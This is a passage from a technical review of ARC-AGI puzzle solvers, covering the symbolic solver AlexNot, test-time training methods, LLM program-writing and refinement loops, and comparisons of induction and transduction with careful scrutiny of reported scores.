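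AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 puzzles out of 120. It took 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. This is an achievement for a system with no neural network, and it is evidence that symbolic methods still have something to offer. But Case and Danger say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI, and they present AlexNot as a proof of concept for hybrids.

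Their comparison with other solvers needs more caution. They describe the 13.33% as on a par with the top three private scores of the 2025 contest, which Chollet and colleagues give as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. It is close to the third score but little more than half the first. It was also measured on the public puzzles, so it is comparable with the private scores only if nothing in AlexNot's design was tuned to those puzzles.

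Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural solver that won the 2025 contest. AlexNot processes all 240 hidden puzzles on the contest's hardware in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the allotted time for NVARC. The combined solver scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods together beat either one alone.

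That inference depends on NVARC's score by itself on the same leaderboard, under the same conditions. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set in 2025, and Das and colleagues list it at 27.6% in their comparison on the public set. These scores differ by more than three percentage points without any contribution from AlexNot, so subtracting either from 31.53% would not measure what the symbolic solver adds.

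## How a model is trained on a puzzle while solving it

Chollet and colleagues thought that fixed weights limited neural networks on ARC. If so, the obvious remedy was to let the weights change for each puzzle. Researchers had been doing the same with text since 2010 and with photographs since 2019.

The version for text, dynamic evaluation, goes back to Mikolov and colleagues. As a language model works through a long document, it predicts each word and then receives the actual word. Dynamic evaluation takes a gradient step on that word before the next prediction. The test stays fair because the model trains only on words it has already tried to predict.

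Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, improved the method in two main ways. They updated the weights after every five words instead of every word, which made the gradients more accurate and reduced the computation. They also pulled the weights a little way back towards their original values at each step:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient + decay rate × (original weights − old weights)

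The last term makes earlier updates fade, so the model follows the current topic. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the method reduced the perplexity of the group's best network from 66.1 to 44.3. A perplexity of 44 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely words. A rival method, which stores recent words in a separate memory and doesn't change the weights, reduced the perplexity of a nearly identical network only to 52.0. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), by the same group, applied the method to transformers.

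Photographs are harder to train on during a test, because they come without the right answer. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem with a practice task whose answers a computer can generate. Their program rotates the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The network uses the same lower layers for this task and for the real one, naming the object in the photograph. The program runs ten gradient steps on the rotation task, names the object using the updated layers, and then discards the updates.

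On video frames, this training raised accuracy across seven kinds of object from 42.4% to 45.2%. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but stayed at 70.2% on aeroplanes, whose angle in the picture is less informative. Sun and colleagues also proved, for a simple class of models, that the training helps when the gradients of the two tasks point in similar directions. The practice task therefore needs to resemble the real one. ARC suits the method because every puzzle comes with a few solved examples, so a solver can practise on the real task.

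"Test-time training" now also refers to a type of network layer that updates a small set of internal weights as it reads a sequence, as an alternative to attention in transformers. NVIDIA explains this use in an introduction to the subject. The ARC solvers described here do not depend on such layers.

### MindsAI brings the method to ARC

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who compete as MindsAI, began using test-time training on ARC in 2023. Chollet and colleagues credit them with pioneering it there. The team's score on the private puzzles rose from 33% at the end of the 2023 contest to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, the highest of any entrant. MindsAI did not release its code, so it could not claim a prize, but many other teams built their own versions of the method.

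Cole and Osman (2025) later described the method in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* and reported a best private score of 58%. Their solver treats one demonstration pair as a test with a known answer and trains the network to predict that answer from the other pairs. It makes more exercises by rotating or flipping the grids, shuffling the colours and reordering the demonstrations.

The solver then answers several rotated or flipped versions of the puzzle, restores the answers to the original orientation, and submits the most common ones. Cole and Osman explain that voting works because a puzzle has one right answer but many wrong ones. If the network is reasonably good, its errors are spread over many different grids, so the correct grid tends to get the most votes.

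They tested each configuration on the 100 private puzzles, with two hours on a single graphics processor:

| Network | Neither method | Voting only | Training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with about 10% of the ARC training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Medium, with all the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, with about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

For the medium network, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. These scores are unusually useful evidence because they come from hidden puzzles and separate the effect of training from that of voting. They are limited, however, because each configuration has only one score and none used training without voting. The large network scored 18 with fixed weights, which is above the 11% that Chollet and colleagues gave as the ceiling for such solvers, but no network in the table came near 39 without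 test-time training.

Without test-time training, the large network solved more puzzles than the medium one, but with it, the large network solved 13 fewer. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. A medium network trained on a tenth of the data would presumably have scored between the small network's 12 and the large network's 26, rather than 39. A larger network also trains more slowly, which matters with a two-hour limit, but Cole and Osman doubt that this explains the whole difference.

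They suggest that long training on ARC-style puzzles gives a network general habits, such as looking for simple rules and checking them against every example. Test-time training can then focus on what is specific to the puzzle. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the scores. It also complicates the claim that gradient descent at inference is sufficient, because the gradient steps helped far more when the network had already been trained extensively by gradient descent on similar puzzles.

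### Exercises from three demonstrations

Akyürek and colleagues published a method of the same kind in 2024, with experiments that remove one part at a time. Cole and Osman describe it as a replication of their own approach. It differs in several details and is easier to assess because its code and experiments are published.

Akyürek and colleagues started with one of Meta's Llama language models, with one, three or eight billion weights. These models solve almost no ARC puzzles when simply prompted with them. The researchers first trained all the weights on synthetic puzzles, generating about 600,000 for each version of the training data. Most came from Re-ARC, Hodel's code for producing new examples of the public training puzzles. The group also had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 small programs that generate new kinds of puzzle.

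Including the new kinds of puzzle lowered the score after test-time training by 5%, so the researchers left them out of their final model. They suspect that such puzzles need better filtering. They also found that a model's score before test-time training poorly predicted its score afterwards, which makes it hard to choose a good starting model without running the whole procedure.

Given a test puzzle, the solver builds exercises by leaving out one demonstration at a time. The small puzzle from earlier, with the rule "mirror left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2", has three demonstrations, so it gives three exercises. If the solver adds two randomly reordered copies of each exercise, it has nine, but at most six are distinct because the two demonstrations left in each can appear in only two orders.

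The exercise that leaves out demo 3 is the most informative of the three, because only demo 3 rules out the colour swap. A network that applies the swap will predict a 1 instead of a 2 in the top right corner of demo 3's output, and the gradient step then makes the 2 more likely. The prompt for this exercise contains only demos 1 and 2, so the correction has to be stored in the weights.

### The same puzzle, turned and recoloured

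Nine exercises are too few to train on for long without the network simply memorising the three outputs. The solver therefore applies the same transformation to every grid in an exercise, both inputs and outputs. Here is demo 2 after a quarter turn clockwise, and again after a further change in which colour 1 trades places with 6 and colour 2 with 7:

```
          As given    Turned      Turned and recoloured

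Input     1 1 0       0 0 1       0 0 6
          0 3 0       0 3 1       0 3 6
          0 0 4       4 0 0       4 0 0

Output    0 2 2       4 0 0       4 0 0
          0 3 0       0 3 2       0 3 7
          4 0 0       0 0 2       0 0 7
```

After the quarter turn, the rule is "mirror top to bottom, then recolour every 1 as 2". After the colour change, it is "mirror top to bottom, then recolour every 6 as 7". The colours and the direction of the mirroring have changed, but the rule is still a reflection followed by a recolouring. A network that trains on many such versions has to infer from each exercise's demonstrations which way to reflect and which colours to change, because it cannot do well by memorising particular grids.

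If *f* is the original rule and *t* the transformation, the new rule undoes *t*, applies *f*, and then reapplies *t*. This works only if *t* loses no information, so the method uses reversible transformations. Recolouring every 1 as 2 throughout an exercise, for example, would make it impossible to tell which 2s had been 1s.

Akyürek and colleagues list 20 transformations, including rotations, flips, shifts of up to four cells, and doubling the size of the grid. The solver also shuffles the colours and the order of the demonstrations. Applying each of the 20 transformations once to the nine exercises, and keeping the originals, would give 189 exercises. A puzzle with four demonstrations would give 252, just over the limit of 250 that the group set to save time.

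Some transformations change the rule more than a rotation does. One attaches each grid's mirror image to its right side. In the small puzzle, this makes every input symmetrical, so mirroring it has no effect. The new rule is to swap the left and right halves and then recolour. The exercise is still valid because its demonstrations follow a consistent rule, but it gives practice in a somewhat different skill.

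### One adapter, one loss, a few hundred steps

Training all eight billion weights separately for each puzzle would take a lot of memory. Akyürek and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. A layer of the network stores its weights in a large table, or matrix, *W*. The adapter consists of two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, and the layer computes with

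*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

apart from a fixed scaling factor on *BA*. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, *W* has about 16.8 million weights. The group's adapters had a rank of 128, meaning that *B* has 128 columns and *A* has 128 rows, so together they have about one million. MindsAI chose to update all the weights, which Cole and Osman preferred for its simplicity and reliability.

The quantity that gradient descent reduces is the network's error on the outputs of each exercise. If an exercise has *n* demonstrations (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and *x* and *y* are the input and output of the pair that the solver has set aside, the loss is

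loss = −ln p(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *x*) − Σ ln p(*y*ₖ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ)

where the sum runs from *k* = 2 to *n*. The first term is the error on the output that was set aside. The sum adds the network's error on each earlier output, given only the demonstrations before it. It leaves out the first output because nobody can infer the rule before seeing an example. When the solver sets aside demo 3 of the small puzzle, the network therefore has to predict the output of demo 2 from demo 1, and then the output of demo 3 from demos 1 and 2.

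Cole and Osman consider greater precision one of the main benefits of test-time training. A network that has found the right rule may still get a cell or two wrong when applying it, and training on the puzzle can remove these errors.

The solver goes through the exercises twice, in batches of one or two, so the maximum of 250 exercises takes 250 to 500 gradient steps. The earlier training on synthetic puzzles took up to 16,000 steps with 32 puzzles in each, or about half a million puzzles in all.

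### Twelve answers and two votes

After the training, the solver puts all three demonstrations and the test input into the prompt, and the network predicts the output. It does this for the original puzzle and for five transformed versions: two rotations and three flips, one of them along the diagonal. Each of the six versions appears with the demonstrations in two orders, which makes 12 predictions. For each cell, the network takes the most probable colour. In early experiments, choosing colours at random in proportion to their probabilities gave no improvement.

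The solver reverses the transformations to return all 12 predictions to the original orientation, and then votes in two stages. First, it shortlists three grids for each version of the puzzle. Each version has only two predictions, so the solver builds further candidates from the most common rows or the most common columns. It then counts how often each grid appears across all the shortlists and submits the top two, breaking ties in favor of answers from the untransformed puzzle.

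Suppose most of the 12 predictions in the small puzzle follow the correct rule, a few follow the colour swap, and one contains a stray error. The solver would submit the answer from the correct rule and the answer from the colour swap.

No single version of the puzzle gave good results, and the diagonal flip was the worst. Voting across the versions improved the score substantially, and voting in two stages worked better than voting in one. The result was close to what the solver would have scored if it had always picked a correct answer when its candidates included one. If the network had learned the rule exactly, every version would lead to the same answer and voting would change nothing. The gain from voting therefore indicates that what it learned depends on how the puzzle is presented, even after hundreds of gradient steps on rotated and flipped versions.

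Once the solver has its two answers, it removes the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

### Which parts matter

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. They used the smallest model, with one billion weights, and removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved, out of 80 | Loss |
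|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29 | |
| No error term for the earlier demonstrations | 26 | 10% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 | 24% |
| Each pair as an exercise by itself, with no demonstrations in the prompt | 18 | 38% |
| No transformed exercises | 13 | 55% |
| No test-time training | 5 | 83% |

The paper gives the 5 and the 29 as percentages in one place, but they must be numbers of puzzles. It reports that the other versions solved 7, 11 and 16 fewer puzzles than the full method, and these drops equal 24%, 38% and 55% only if the full method solved 29.

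With 80 puzzles, a difference of three could easily be due to chance, so the benefit of the extra error term is uncertain. The larger differences are more convincing. The transformed exercises contributed most. People wrote the code that generates them, and it is disputed whether this amounts to putting symbolic knowledge into the solver. Gradient descent on the demonstrations alone still raised the score from 5 to 13, though the network's earlier training had included transformed puzzles.

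Training on each pair by itself probably does worse because the transformed pairs then contradict one another. For example, one exercise requires the network to mirror a grid left to right and another requires it to mirror a similar grid top to bottom, but nothing in the prompt shows which is wanted unless the other demonstrations are included. The method therefore seems to work partly by making the network better at using examples in its prompt, as well as by storing the rule in its weights.

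An adapter shared across puzzles does worse than a separate adapter for each one. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so gradient steps that help with one may interfere with another.

The group also tried larger models. Before test-time training, larger models scored higher. Afterwards, the models with one and three billion weights scored the same. Test-time training seems to make up for some of a small model's disadvantage, though 80 puzzles are too few to detect a modest difference.

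### The scores on the full sets

On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, the model with eight billion weights scored 18.3% without test-time training and 47.1% with it. The 2024 preprint gives the score without test-time training as 18.3% in its table but 39.3% in its text. The higher figure would make the gain less than eight percentage points instead of nearly 29. The revised version, which the group presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 18.3% in both places.

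The 39.3% comes from a different system, BARC, which Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, developed at about the same time. BARC combines a program-writing model with a neural network that predicts grids directly, and the network alone scored 39.3% with BARC's own form of test-time training. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their procedure to the same network, it scored 53.0%, the result that became widely known. Adding BARC's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%.

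Switching from BARC's procedure to the new one raised the score of BARC's network by 13.7 percentage points. The new procedure trains a separate adapter for each puzzle, uses more transformations, and votes in two stages. Replacing the group's own network with BARC's added 5.9 points when both used the new procedure. Neither comparison isolates the effect of gradient descent, because the new procedure also includes the vote.

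The abstract's claim of "up to 6× higher accuracy" refers to the rise from 5 to 29 on the 80 puzzles with the smallest model. Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.6 with the largest model on the full set.

The adapter method was only part of the system that scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues list this score under Akyürek's name as a result of test-time training. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the entry as a joint submission by the MIT and Cornell teams, improved by training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles from Cornell. Akyürek and colleagues call it their ensemble solution. ARC Prize gives no separate score for the network.

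The joint system scored 62.8% on the public evaluation puzzles, 15.3 points more than on the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues treat a difference of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting. If the network alone lost the same proportion of its score, its 53.0% would fall to about 40%, but this is only a rough guess. MindsAI's 55.5% and the 53.5% with which the ARChitects won the 2024 contest are better evidence that test-time training works on hidden puzzles, because both are scores on the private set from solvers that trained on each puzzle.

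### Hardware, tuning and possible leakage

One weakness Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge is that their largest model needed about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. The contest allowed the same time but only on much weaker hardware, so they could not enter. This is a limitation of their system more than of test-time training in general, since Cole and Osman's medium network ran within two hours on a single P100, one of the weaker processors the contest allowed.

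They also used the 80 development puzzles to choose the transformations and training settings, and those puzzles came from the same public set on which they reported their final scores. So a fifth of the puzzles used to calculate the 47.1% and 53.0% scores had already influenced the design. The group saw little variation between runs in preliminary checks, but the preprint does not analyze the variation in ARC scores in detail.

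The Llama models may also have seen the public puzzles in their original training. The group points out that the models did extremely poorly on these puzzles before the additional training, so they probably hadn't simply memorised the answers, but earlier exposure could still have helped in subtler ways. Such exposure would also have affected the 18.3% baseline, so it is a more serious problem for the final score than for the size of the improvement.

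### Examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

Without test-time training, the demonstrations in the prompt can affect only the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its prediction. Some researchers have suggested that this computation in effect runs a learning algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues reply that in experiments, learning from the prompt does not always resemble any standard algorithm.

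Gradient descent lets the network correct a wrong guess about the rule. When the demonstrations are only in the prompt, the network makes its prediction in one pass, and nothing checks an early guess against a known answer. Cole and Osman give the example of a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A network might pick the thinnest line instead, because that fits the first few demonstrations, and then process everything else based on that mistake. During test-time training, the wrong guess produces an error on some exercise. The gradient step changes the weights, and the network processes the whole puzzle again with the new weights.

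This account also fits Cole and Osman's observation that larger networks did better than smaller ones when the weights were fixed. A network with more and wider layers can relate more parts of the puzzle to one another in a single pass. Test-time training gives a smaller network many passes and corrects its weights after each batch of exercises.

These solvers combine the two ways of learning. The demonstrations are in the prompt during every exercise and again when the network gives its final answer. The ARC experiments cannot show how much of the benefit depends on grids and their convenient symmetries, so Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of text task for language models. These include arithmetic, logical deduction and recommending films. The solver had ten examples of each kind and used no transformations designed for the task.

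Akyürek and colleagues report that the model answered 40.9% of the questions correctly with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% with test-time training on the same ten examples. They repeated the experiment with five different selections of examples, and the standard error of each average was about 0.2 percentage points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. This experiment is a fairer test of gradient descent than the ARC results are, because both conditions used the same examples and the method used no hand-written transformations.

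The effect of test-time training varied widely across the 27 tasks. It improved the score by at least five points on nine tasks and by two to five points on three more. On 13 tasks, the score changed by less than two points in either direction. The score fell by two to five points on a task about reading a table of penguins, and by at least five points on a task about evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

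Some of the largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, came on tasks whose examples share a definite structure. In one, the model must close a series of brackets in the right order. The results show that ten examples and some gradient steps can make a transformer much better at a task that seems well suited to a symbolic program. They do not refute Hanley and colleagues' theoretical argument about brackets, because the tests nest brackets only to a limited depth.

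Scores hardly changed on some tasks, including multi-step arithmetic and logical deduction. These tasks require several steps, and the model had to answer without writing out its working. The group notes that test-time training could be combined with written reasoning, but did not test this. A shared adapter improved the score on BIG-Bench Hard after reducing it on ARC, so the choice between one adapter and many depends on how much the tasks have in common.

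## Language models that write programs, and whether they solve the same puzzles

A language model doesn't have to predict the output grid of a puzzle. It can instead write a program that produces the grid, in an ordinary programming language such as Python. For the small puzzle whose rule is "mirror left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2", the model would read the three demonstration pairs as text and might write this:

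```
def transform(grid):
    mirrored = [row[::-1] for row in grid]
    return [[2 if cell == 1 else cell for cell in row] for row in mirrored]
```

As in older program search, the solver tests the function on the demonstrations before using it on the test input. Nobody has to write a mirroring operation in advance, because Python can express any rule that a computer can carry out. The language model narrows the search because its training on a great deal of human code makes it far more likely to write some programs than others.

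Language models that write programs still rely on explicit search, because a single attempt often fails. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of writing a correct program for a puzzle. Among 2,048 independent attempts, at least one will be correct 87% of the time, and checking the programs against the demonstrations will usually identify it. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same number of attempts would succeed only 2% of the time. This kind of search builds on the model's existing ability, but it helps little when the model would almost never write down the rule.

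According to ARC Prize, Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle. It scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 42% on the public ones. Akyürek and colleagues list a score of 9% for GPT-4o alone on the public set. Both used the same weights, so the difference comes from Greenblatt's prompts and from generating and checking many programs.

ARC Prize concluded from this and similar results that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the computation used, as long as an external check can identify the correct answer. ARC tasks only partly meet that condition, because a program can fit every demonstration and still fail on the test grid.

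### From many drafts to a refinement loop

Jeremy Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's result made him wonder how much further existing models could go. His system had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, ranked them by how well they did on the demonstrations, and put the best ones into new prompts that asked for improved versions. It wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and kept some that differed from the highest-ranked ones, in case those could not be improved into a solution. In December 2024, ARC Prize measured the system's score on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at 53.6%, compared with 14% for the same model without the system.

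Berman's method is a refinement loop in which the system proposes a candidate, checks it, revises it using the result, and repeats. For the small puzzle, a first program might give the grid a half-turn and then recolour it. This reproduces demo 1 but puts the two 2s of demo 2 in the bottom row instead of the top. The model then revises the program with this error in its prompt, which is evidence for replacing the half-turn with a mirroring. A fresh attempt would start without that evidence.

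ARC Prize (2025) made the refinement loop the theme of its review of the year, but used the term much more broadly than this section does. It included gradient descent that adjusts a network's weights to solve one puzzle, and long written reasoning in which a model corrects itself. The loops described here count as explicit search because their candidates are separate programs or instructions that the system can compare.

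Eric Pang's 2025 system also evolves Python programs, but it keeps a library of them across puzzles. According to Context7, a website that summarises software projects, the library starts empty, and the system adds promising programs to it and includes relevant ones in the prompts for later puzzles. The library grows like DreamCoder's vocabulary, but the system avoids DreamCoder's difficulty in getting started because the language model can write Python while the library is still empty. The system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 a puzzle, while comparable systems cost between $29 and $400, according to Context7. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 26.0%, at $3.97 a puzzle according to Kellogg (2025).

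In all three systems, the model's weights stay fixed. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, which also trains the model on its own search attempts. Most attempts are wrong, but a program that fails on one puzzle correctly solves another whose outputs are whatever the program produces. For example, the half-turn program fails on demo 2, where it gives 4 0 0, 0 3 0 and 0 2 2. If those rows replace the original output, and the other demonstrations change in the same way, the program correctly solves a new and valid puzzle. Gradient descent on many such pairs of puzzles and programs makes the model a better programmer, and the next round of search uses the improved model.

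SOAR samples about 3,000 programs per puzzle, refines them to bring the total to about 6,000, and takes a majority vote. It reached 52% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 with openly available models. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports more than 55% when several such models, of seven to 123 billion weights, pool their programs. These scores are on published puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable with Berman's 53.6%. Search and gradient descent make each other more effective in SOAR, so it is hard to use as evidence for one over the other.

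### Rules in English

Berman's next system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, kept the evolutionary search but replaced Python programs with plain English instructions. He had concluded that code for many ARC-AGI-2 rules becomes long and fragile because the rules need so much judgement about context. xAI's model Grok-4 writes the instructions for turning the input into the output. Other copies of the model apply each instruction to the demonstration inputs, and the system scores it by how many outputs they get right, with partial credit for correct cells.

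The system begins with 30 instructions. If none is perfect, it shows the model where the outputs of the best five went wrong and revises each instruction. If that also fails, it puts the five best instructions into one prompt and asks for five new ones that combine their strengths. Berman found that adding more material to the prompt didn't always help, because the model sometimes lost focus or ran out of room to reason.

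This makes at most 40 candidates, compared with 500 in his earlier system and 2,048 in Greenblatt's. The count understates the computation, since Grok-4 reasons at length about each one. Still, the comparison suggests that a stronger model needs less search.

One of the main advantages of programs over English instructions is that their errors are easier to trace. Python code does the same thing every time, so a wrong output means the program is wrong. When a language model follows an English instruction and produces a wrong grid, the instruction may be wrong or the model may have misapplied it. A vague instruction can also pass because the model guesses the intended meaning. Berman's records give reason to worry about this, since they include more than 100,000 traces of models producing obviously false instructions. He also describes models that call an object symmetrical when it plainly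 isn't and can't see the error when corrected.

Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman compares these scores with those on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses semi-private puzzles. However, Trelis describes Berman's and Pang's ARC-AGI-2 results as scores on the public set.

Pang's system, which also used Grok-4 but wrote Python programs, did nearly as well. It scored 2.5 percentage points lower on ARC-AGI-1, at less than a third of the cost, and 3.4 points lower on ARC-AGI-2, or about four puzzles in a set of 120. The two systems differ in more than the language of their candidate solutions, so this doesn't settle whether English is better. But the small gaps make it hard to believe that Python was what held the earlier system back.

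### How much the loop adds

The company Poetiq built a refinement system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that the system raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Each additional puzzle solved therefore cost about $130, compared with about $2.60 for each puzzle Gemini solved alone. Poetiq reports similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 a puzzle. ARC Prize adds that such systems are still built for one kind of task, and that they work only where the model's existing knowledge covers the subject well and answers can be checked.

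Imbue (2026) gives more useful figures for separating the effect of the loop from that of the model, because the company ran one evolution system, with the same prompts, on several models. With Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 a puzzle. With Gemini 3 Flash it rose from 34.0% to 61.4%, at $2.42. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95%, at $8.71. The loop therefore added 22 points to Kimi's score and 27 to Flash's. Within the loop, switching from Kimi to Flash also added 27 points, and switching from Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro added about 34 more. These are the company's own measurements.

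Confluence Labs, another company, reports that its system, in which language models write programs, scores 97.9% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 at $11.77 a puzzle. The result is self-reported, and the puzzles and their answers are online, so it is poor evidence of how well the system handles unfamiliar rules. It does indicate that programs can express nearly all the rules in ARC-AGI-2, which Berman's reason for leaving Python had put in doubt.

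### One network, trained for two jobs

These systems use different models, prompts and budgets, so their scores can't show whether writing programs and predicting grids solve different puzzles. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, ran the controlled comparison. They took a Llama model with eight billion weights and trained one copy to write Python programs and another to predict output grids. Both copies had the same architecture and trained on the same puzzles. If *D* stands for a puzzle's demonstration pairs, *x* for the test input, *y* for its output and *f* for the program behind the puzzle, the two losses were

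program writer: −ln p(*f* | *D*, *x*)

grid predictor: −ln p(*y* | *D*, *x*)

Training the program writer requires puzzles whose programs are known. The researchers wrote 100 such programs by hand, each solving one public training puzzle. They gave each program an English description and a function that generates random inputs suited to it. Language models then recombined the descriptions into ideas for new puzzles and wrote the code for them, using similar hand-written programs as examples. Running this code produced the grids. The researchers discarded puzzles whose programs gave different results on different runs or did arithmetic on the digits standing for colours.

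The programs still use hand-written knowledge, in the form of a library of functions for tasks such as finding objects and detecting symmetries. But the model can also write any Python code without the library, so a missing function doesn't put a rule out of reach, whereas a missing operation would have in the older solvers. Adding more hand-written programs soon stopped improving the scores, but generating more puzzles from them continued to help.

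During the test, the program writer generates 2,048 programs and keeps those that reproduce every demonstration, while the grid predictor outputs its most probable grids. If none of the programs fit, the program writer has clearly failed, but there is no comparable check on the grid predictor, which always gives an answer. The combined system therefore uses the programs if any fit and otherwise uses the grid predictor.

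These scores are from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. The models in the first two rows trained on 100,000 puzzles, generated by a different language model for each row. The third row is a later, larger version.

| Version | Program writer | Grid predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles described by GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Puzzles described by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
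| Up to 400,000 puzzles, more computation | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

Neither kind of model is clearly better, and which one leads depends on the quality of the training puzzles, which affects the program-writing model much more. Each kind failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. Any two networks will disagree on some puzzles by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind with different random seeds. The puzzles a model solved correlated strongly with those solved by other models of its kind, but not with those solved by the other kind.

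The third row is impressive but less well controlled. The grid predictor had 100,000 extra training examples that the program writer lacked, and it also used test-time training and a vote across transformed versions of the puzzle. Without test-time training or voting, it scored 29.1%, below the program writer. Test-time training alone raised its score to 39.3%, voting alone to 35.3%, and both together to 43.0%. The program writer also had a larger budget, with 20,000 programs per puzzle.

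### Counting in code, judging shapes by eye

On ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles grouped by concept, the program writer did best at counting, while the grid predictor was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Li and colleagues also found that programs did better when a puzzle combined several concepts. Each ConceptARC puzzle illustrates only one, which may be why the grid predictor excelled there. These results support one premise of the argument for symbolic search, that explicit programs are good at composing rules, but they also show that programs are weaker on one class of puzzles.

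Programs that fit the demonstrations were wrong on the test grid about 9% of the time. One such program chose a shape's new colour by counting its cells, with cut-offs at 10, 20 and 30 that happened to match the demonstrations. About half of these incorrect programs were for puzzles where most of the fitting programs gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have rejected them.

Li and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training, their two models should in theory converge on the same answers, because transformers can approximate any function. If that is right, the difference in which puzzles they solve depends on how much training they have had, and it could shrink or disappear as they improve. Li and colleagues also lean towards another explanation, that some rules are symbolic by nature and others perceptual, and they compare the two models with deliberate and intuitive thinking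 in people.

The researchers tested the combination on hidden puzzles only in a much reduced form, because the full version needed more compute than the contest allowed. With a few hundred programs per puzzle and no test-time training, the program writer solved 4% of the hidden puzzles, the grid predictor 18%, and the two together 19%. The same restrictions cut the program writer's score on the public puzzles from 38% to 14%. Because it needs so much compute, this is a weak test of whether it complements the grid predictor. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the large gains on the public puzzles carry over to hidden ones.

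### From 42.2% to 73.5%

BARC, by Li and colleagues, combines a grid predictor and a program writer. With the test-time training of Akyürek and colleagues, the grid predictor reached 53.0% alone and 61.9% together with the program writer. Akyürek and colleagues report that the grid predictor then solved 73.5% of the puzzles the program writer solved, up from 42.2% before their procedure.

They read the larger overlap as a sign that test-time training helps the network learn systematic patterns like those that programs capture. If so, the network's weights now encode much of what the other model writes out in code, which weakens the case for explicit programs.

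The two percentages are hard to compare directly because they probably describe different versions of the models. If the large models in the last row of the table had overlapped by only 42.2%, together they would have solved about 65% of the puzzles, well above the 56.8% they actually solved. The same overlap between the small models in the first row implies a joint score of 19.9%, very close to the 19.5% that Li and colleagues report. So the 42.2% most likely comes from a network that scored 13.5%, had seen far fewer training puzzles and did no test-time training. A network that solves four times as many puzzles will naturally solve more of any given subset.

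A fairer baseline is the large grid predictor with Li and colleagues' own test-time training. The combined score implies that it solved at most about 64% of the puzzles the program writer solved. The new procedure raised that share to 73.5%, an increase that could be as small as ten percentage points. The network's score on all puzzles also rose by ten points, from 43.0% to 53.0%. The figures are therefore compatible with the network improving at ARC in general, without a particular shift towards the puzzles the program writer solves.

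Even if both methods solved exactly the same puzzles, we still wouldn't know what the network had learned, because each puzzle tests its rule on only one or a few new grids. The Python function for the small puzzle works on a grid of any size and content. We could test whether a network trained on that puzzle has learned something equivalent by generating hundreds more inputs and checking its answers. The input generators that Li and colleagues wrote by hand for their training puzzles would allow this test.

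### What the program writer still adds

About a quarter of the program writer's puzzles remained beyond the network. If the program writer solved 38% of the set, as in Li and colleagues' final version, that is roughly 40 puzzles out of 400. Li and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated test-time training does not fully replace program synthesis. For these two models, they are right. The benefit of adding the program writer, however, was smaller the better the network already was:

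| Grid predictor and test-time training | Alone | With the program writer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by Li and colleagues | 43.0% | 56.8% | 13.8 |
| Both by Akyürek and colleagues | 47.1% | 58.5% | 11.4 |
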